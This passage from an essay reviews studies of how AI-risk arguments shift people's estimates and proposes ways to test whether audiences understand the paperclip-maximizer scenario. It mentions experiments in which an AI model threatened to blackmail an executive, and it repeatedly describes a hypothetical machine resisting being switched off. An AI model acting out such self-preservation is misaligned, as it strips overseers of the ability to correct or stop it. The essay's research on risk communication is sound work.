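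The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
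| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the argument. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing.

We would expect this pattern if the newcomers had learned an argument that the others already knew, but also if newcomers are easier to impress. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. But a good performance can make people confident too. Among those who had known only a little, average confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale in about an hour, on a question that divides experts. Whether that is a good result depends on how they would have defended their new estimates, which nobody asked them to do.

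The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, which probably explains why its average estimate was already above 50%. The question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which may have raised the figure further. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper. The survey was anonymous, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard someone argue for a high number may feel some pressure to report one.

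### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four polls, of about 570 Americans in total, that included a comparison message. The result is awkward for researchers who test AI risk arguments. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

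One of the eleven arguments was a control. Its introduction, like the others', presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling. It ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk, ahead of two serious arguments. The argument that many experts are worried ranked last. A reader suggested that this was because it gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate, and people who had started with a higher figure moved towards it.

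In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. The average rise was about 1.3%, much smaller than in Georgiadis's surveys. News articles and videos contain more than a short argument does, so they may be more persuasive. Some of the larger rise may also have come from people giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted, but without a control group nobody can say how much.

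The polls also suggest that mentioning counterarguments can lower people's estimates. When the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 80 times. In rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. However, the rounds may have differed in other ways, and the researchers call the work "small and scrappy".

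Some people may have lowered their estimates of the risk because they found the counterarguments convincing, and others because they saw a list of objections and assumed the argument must be weak. One reader proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help distinguish these explanations. A campaigner who judged a message by how far it raised estimates would drop the counterarguments, but a speaker who wants the audience to understand the dispute has to keep them and shouldn't treat lower estimates as a failure.

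### When the questions change the answer

People's answers depend partly on the response format. AI Impacts had people type a number, move a slider or press a button for a range such as 5% to 25%. Estimates moved more, both up and down, with the slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who used the buttons gave lower estimates before they had read anything. The researchers think that buttons for "under 1%" and "1% to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

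This kind of random movement matters for Georgiadis's results because Georgiadis counted a rise as an effect but a fall as no effect. Suppose an article does nothing, and out of 100 people, 30 happen to give a higher answer the second time and 30 a lower one. A researcher using this rule would report that the article worked on 30% of them. The change in the average avoids this problem because rises and falls cancel out.

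At Harvard, people chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Someone whose estimate went from 59% to 61% would move from the "40–60%" range to the "60–80%" range and be counted as going from 50% to 70%. The median answer moved between these same two ranges, so it is accurate to report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only 6.4 points, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

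A worse problem arises when the second set of questions differs from the first. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 Americans with no background in computing. One group of 97 people read extracts from three alarming texts: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an executive. The other four groups read neutral explanations of either the large language models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products.

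Readers of the alarming texts lowered their average rating of AI's effect on society from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where higher is more positive, and became less confident that testing could make AI safe. In the other groups, the average rating rose slightly.

Hou and colleagues' result was inconclusive on whether a text affected people's views about humans possibly losing control of AI. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the idea that the text had an effect with how well they fit the idea that it had none. A factor of 1 favours neither, and they treated anything between about 0.33 and 3 as inconclusive. The factor for loss of control was 0.68.

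The questions may explain this. The researchers asked about different statements before and after, to avoid repeating themselves. One earlier statement was that people might come to rely too much on AI for important decisions, while a later one was that people might no longer be able to turn AI off. The later statements go further, so it is not surprising that average agreement fell in all five groups. It fell by 0.14 among people who read the alarming texts and by between 0.29 and 0.75 among the others.

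So the alarming texts may have made people more concerned about losing control of AI than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the alarmed group, not whether it differed from the change in the others. Someone who saw only that group's figures might conclude that alarming texts make people slightly less worried about losing control.

### Comparing one text with another

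For a speaker choosing between two scenarios, the most useful experiments give different people different texts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. Three were a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, a summary of worries about AI by Stuart Russell, and a well-known essay about dangerous technologies in general. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

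The experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. Their views barely changed, and Field found no significant differences between the passages. Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Groups that small can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. That is roughly three times the average effect of the frightening messages that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed, so the vivid passage could have had a sizeable effect that Field missed.

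Only about 10% of the experts Field invited took part, and those with strong opinions about AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

Hou and colleagues had enough participants to look for smaller differences. They mainly wanted to test whether describing AI in human terms matters. Some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures.

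Saying that a machine "wants" more paperclips therefore probably doesn't change how dangerous people think AI is, at least in a single session. But this experiment can't show whether such wording leads people to think the machine has feelings or bears them ill will, which is the misreading a speaker should worry about. None of the 13 measures covered this. They were about such things as who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors.

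Measuring how much a text changes readers' concern doesn't show what they understood. In a pilot study by Wilson, a hundred people each read one of four short texts and said how much it had changed their concern. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average, and an explanation of instrumental convergence had the lowest. The differences could easily be due to chance, and a fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. But even if a larger study confirmed the order, a campaigner who chose the story over the explanation for that reason wouldn't know whether its readers could say why an AI system would resist being switched off.

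### Nobody tested understanding

None of the five main studies tested whether people understood the orthogonality thesis or whether they mistook a scenario for a forecast. The same is true of Wilson's pilot, of the survey in which Trippenbach and colleagues had people choose the most compelling message, and of the experiments on distraction and fear.

AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, but people who misunderstand an argument often say they understand it. Field asked experts how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", and 63% had at most heard of it. This only measured whether they knew the term, and some of them evidently believed something similar without knowing it, since about half the experts agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

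The closest thing to a test of understanding was a quiz that Hou and colleagues used to exclude people who had not read the texts properly. It included questions about what "goal drift" meant and how an AI might seek power. But anyone who had skimmed the text could rule out wrong answers such as "An AI running out of memory" and "Generating art, writing essays, and designing products", and the researchers kept 97 of the 100 people who read the alarming texts. They did not report whether people who scored higher reacted differently.

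Field also asked an open question about what people found implausible in their passage. One expert complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending trends on a graph into the future. Those readers were treating their passage as a prediction, and they were right to, since Aschenbrenner did intend to predict the future. The same question would be a good way to find readers who mistake an illustrative scenario for a prediction.

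The five studies also differ in ways that affect how far anyone can trust their results:

| Study | Comparison message | Who took part | How people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis | None | 500 people, most or all of them paid | A ranking and a percentage |
| AI Impacts | An argument about music | About 570 Americans | A typed number, a slider or buttons |
| Kestin and Soares | None | 89 people who chose to attend a talk | Seven ranges |
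| Hou and colleagues | Neutral articles, but not used to judge the alarming ones | 815 paid participants, 97 of whom read the alarming articles | Mostly five-point scales |
| Field | An article that did not mention existential risk | 111 experts, about a tenth of those invited | Five-point scales |

People in all five could probably guess what interested the researchers, but the pressure to agree was greatest at Harvard, where they had just heard the speaker in person. None of the researchers questioned people again days or weeks later, which is a serious gap for anyone who uses scenarios, because Green and Brock found that many readers forget within minutes whether a story was labelled as fiction.

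### Start with interviews

*Risk Communication*, by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, describes the mental models approach, a method for finding out what people understand about a risk. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. Specialists first draw a diagram of how the risk arises, based on what experts know. They then interview members of the audience, use a questionnaire to find out how common each belief is, write the message and test it.

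The interviews come early because the wording of a survey question already tells people something about the subject and leaves them little room to raise their own ideas. *Investing in a good pair of wellies*, a study of how people interpret the language of climate change, explains this problem. Its interviewers began with questions such as what "three words or phrases" came to mind when people thought about adapting to climate change.

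Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, argue that nobody can know how well a message works without finding out how people interpret it. (This is Kara Morgan, not the Granger Morgan of *Risk Communication*.) A speaker who has told the paperclip story fifty times will find it hard to guess how an audience interprets it, because the intended meaning seems obvious to the speaker by then.

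The method usually assumes that experts understand a risk better than the public does, so any difference between the two is something to correct. That assumption needs to change for AI, because experts disagree on whether AI will escape human control, whereas they broadly agree on how a house fills with radon gas. The diagram should therefore show the argument and where people dispute it, without treating the conclusion as correct. For the paperclip story, it might run from an unintended goal, through a reason to prevent shutdown and the power to do so, to a disaster. The speaker would write the main objection beside each arrow, such as that people might notice in time. The diagram would leave out paperclips because they are part of the story, not the argument.

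Fifteen interviews are enough to find the common misreadings. If one person in five misreads a story in a particular way, the chance that at least one of fifteen randomly chosen people will do so is:

1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 0.96, or 96%

Fifteen interviews have a 79% chance of revealing a misreading that affects one person in ten, but they can't show how common it is. Morgan and colleagues say in their chapter *Confirmatory Questionnaires* that a hundred or more interviews could give a fairly accurate estimate, but few people have the resources for that many, so a questionnaire comes next.

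An interviewer should talk to people who have not heard the speaker before, and should not be the speaker, since few people will tell someone to their face that a story made no sense. The interview might go like this:

1. Before the story: "What comes to mind when you hear that AI might threaten humanity?" This shows whether the person is already thinking of terrorists, robots or unemployment.
2. After the story: "A friend missed that. What would you tell them it was about?" The interviewer writes down the answer word for word.
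3. "Why did the machine do what it did?" Someone who answers "because it was evil" or "because it was badly programmed" has missed the machine's reason for preventing a shutdown.
4. "Which parts of the story could be different without changing the point?"
5. "Was there anything you didn't believe?"

The interviewer should avoid the words "example", "prediction" and "thought experiment" until the person has used one. "Tell me more about that" is a safe follow-up to almost any answer. An answer such as "so they think this is going to happen" is more useful to the speaker than a rating out of ten.

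### Questions that separate "this shows why" from "this will happen"

The interviews will provide ideas for a questionnaire. The questions below are for the paperclip story. They all make sense after either version given in an earlier section, the one that describes events in 2035 as if they had happened or the one that begins with "Imagine".

| Question | Answer that fits the argument | What another answer may mean |
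|---|---|---|
| What is the author mainly claiming? (a) Someone will probably build a machine like this. (b) A machine with a harmless goal could have a reason to harm people. (c) Companies should give AI clearer instructions. (d) I'm not sure. | (b) | (a) is a literal reading, and (c) treats the problem as a careless order |
| If nobody ever builds a paperclip machine, will that show that the author was wrong? | No | The person took the story as a forecast |
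| Would a machine that cared only about counting grains of sand also have a reason to stop people from switching it off? | Yes | The person thinks paperclips are essential to the argument |
| Suppose the machine cares only about the paperclips it makes today, and people plan to switch it off tomorrow. Does it have the same reason to stop them? | No | The person has learned that AI always resists, but not why |
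| Would the author expect a much cleverer machine to give up making paperclips? | No | The person has missed the orthogonality thesis |
| Does the machine in the story have to hate people? | No | The person thinks the danger is malice |
| How likely do you think it is that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power? | No right answer | |
| Which step of the argument do you find least convincing? | No right answer | |

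Several of these questions are about what the author thinks, because a reader can understand a claim without accepting it. A philosopher who is sure that a cleverer machine would give up paperclips can still report correctly that the author disagrees. Likewise, someone who believes for their own reasons that AI will destroy humanity hasn't misread the story if they understand that the author is only giving an example.

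The question about grains of sand uses a goal that appears in neither version. A question about stamps would only test memory, because the careful version already includes the example of a stamp-making machine that would have the same reason to resist. The question about today's paperclips is meant to catch people who have decided that "the machine is dangerous" is always the safe answer.

The right answers depend on the scenario. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess, so someone who called it a prediction would be partly right. The questionnaire would then have to ask how confident the authors were and whether 2027 was their most likely year or the middle of their range. The speaker should write down the correct answers before showing anyone the questions. If that is hard, the scenario itself probably doesn't make its claims clear.

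An open question should come before all of these, because option (b) more or less tells people the point of the story. "In one or two sentences, what was the point?" is enough. Two people who don't know which version each participant read should then sort the answers independently, so that their hopes for the new version don't affect the results.

### A randomised comparison

Once the questions work, the speaker can compare the two versions of the story. A computer assigns each person to one version at random, so the groups should be similar in everything except what they read. People need to answer only once, after reading, and a survey beforehand would mostly give away the story's subject.

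It helps to add a third group that reads an unrelated text of about the same length. Its estimates of the likelihood of disaster show what people would have said without the story. If readers of the first version give much higher estimates than this group and readers of the second do not, though both understand the argument equally well, then the difference comes from the first version's drama rather than its reasons.

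The number of people needed depends mainly on how small a difference the speaker wants to detect. Suppose that 40% of people read the old version literally, and the speaker hopes that the new version will reduce this to 30%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there isn't one, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real, which they call 80% power. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

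(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

So the speaker needs about 350 people in each group, or 700 in total, to compare the two versions. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% would take about 80 in each group, but detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take nearly 1,500. With 50 people in each group, as Georgiadis used, the chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% is about 18%. A speaker who ran such a small test would probably conclude that the new version was no better, even though it had prevented a misreading for one listener in ten.

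Suppose the test finds that 140 of 350 people read the old version literally, compared with 105 of 350 for the new one. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. The new version is very likely better, but the improvement might be small.

The speaker should also ask the open question again two weeks later, since an audience may remember the factories and forget the word "Imagine". If the speaker expects 30% of people not to reply, each group has to start with about 500 people to end with 350.

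Most speakers have no money for this. A teacher or a local campaigner can still do the interviews, and can ask an audience to write the point of the story on an unsigned slip of paper before the discussion starts. Thirty slips are too few to show which of two similar versions is better, but they are enough to reveal a common misunderstanding, for example if twelve people write that a paperclip company will destroy the world.

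### When to rewrite

The speaker should decide what would count as a bad result before collecting answers, because almost any result looks tolerable afterwards. There is no research on how many literal readings are too many. One in five seems a reasonable limit for a talk where people can ask questions. The limit for an article should probably be lower, because readers can't ask the author what it meant.

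If too many people take the story as a prediction, it needs fewer dates and names and more words such as "imagine" and "would". If people remember the paperclips but can't say why the machine resists, it usually helps to state the reason before the machine resists and to cut some of the events. If they get the question about sand right and the one about today's paperclips wrong, they have learned the rule but not when it applies. The speaker can then add a sentence about a machine that would have no reason to resist.

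A vaguer story may produce fewer literal readings only because people no longer know what it was about. The speaker should therefore reject a new version that reduces literal readings if it also reduces the share of people who can explain why the machine acted as it did. If people understand a version straight away but take it literally two weeks later, the story needs more reminders that it is an illustration.

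A change in people's estimates of how likely a disaster is should not by itself lead to a rewrite of the scenario. Neither should an answer such as "A machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop us switching it off, but I think we'd spot the goal during testing."
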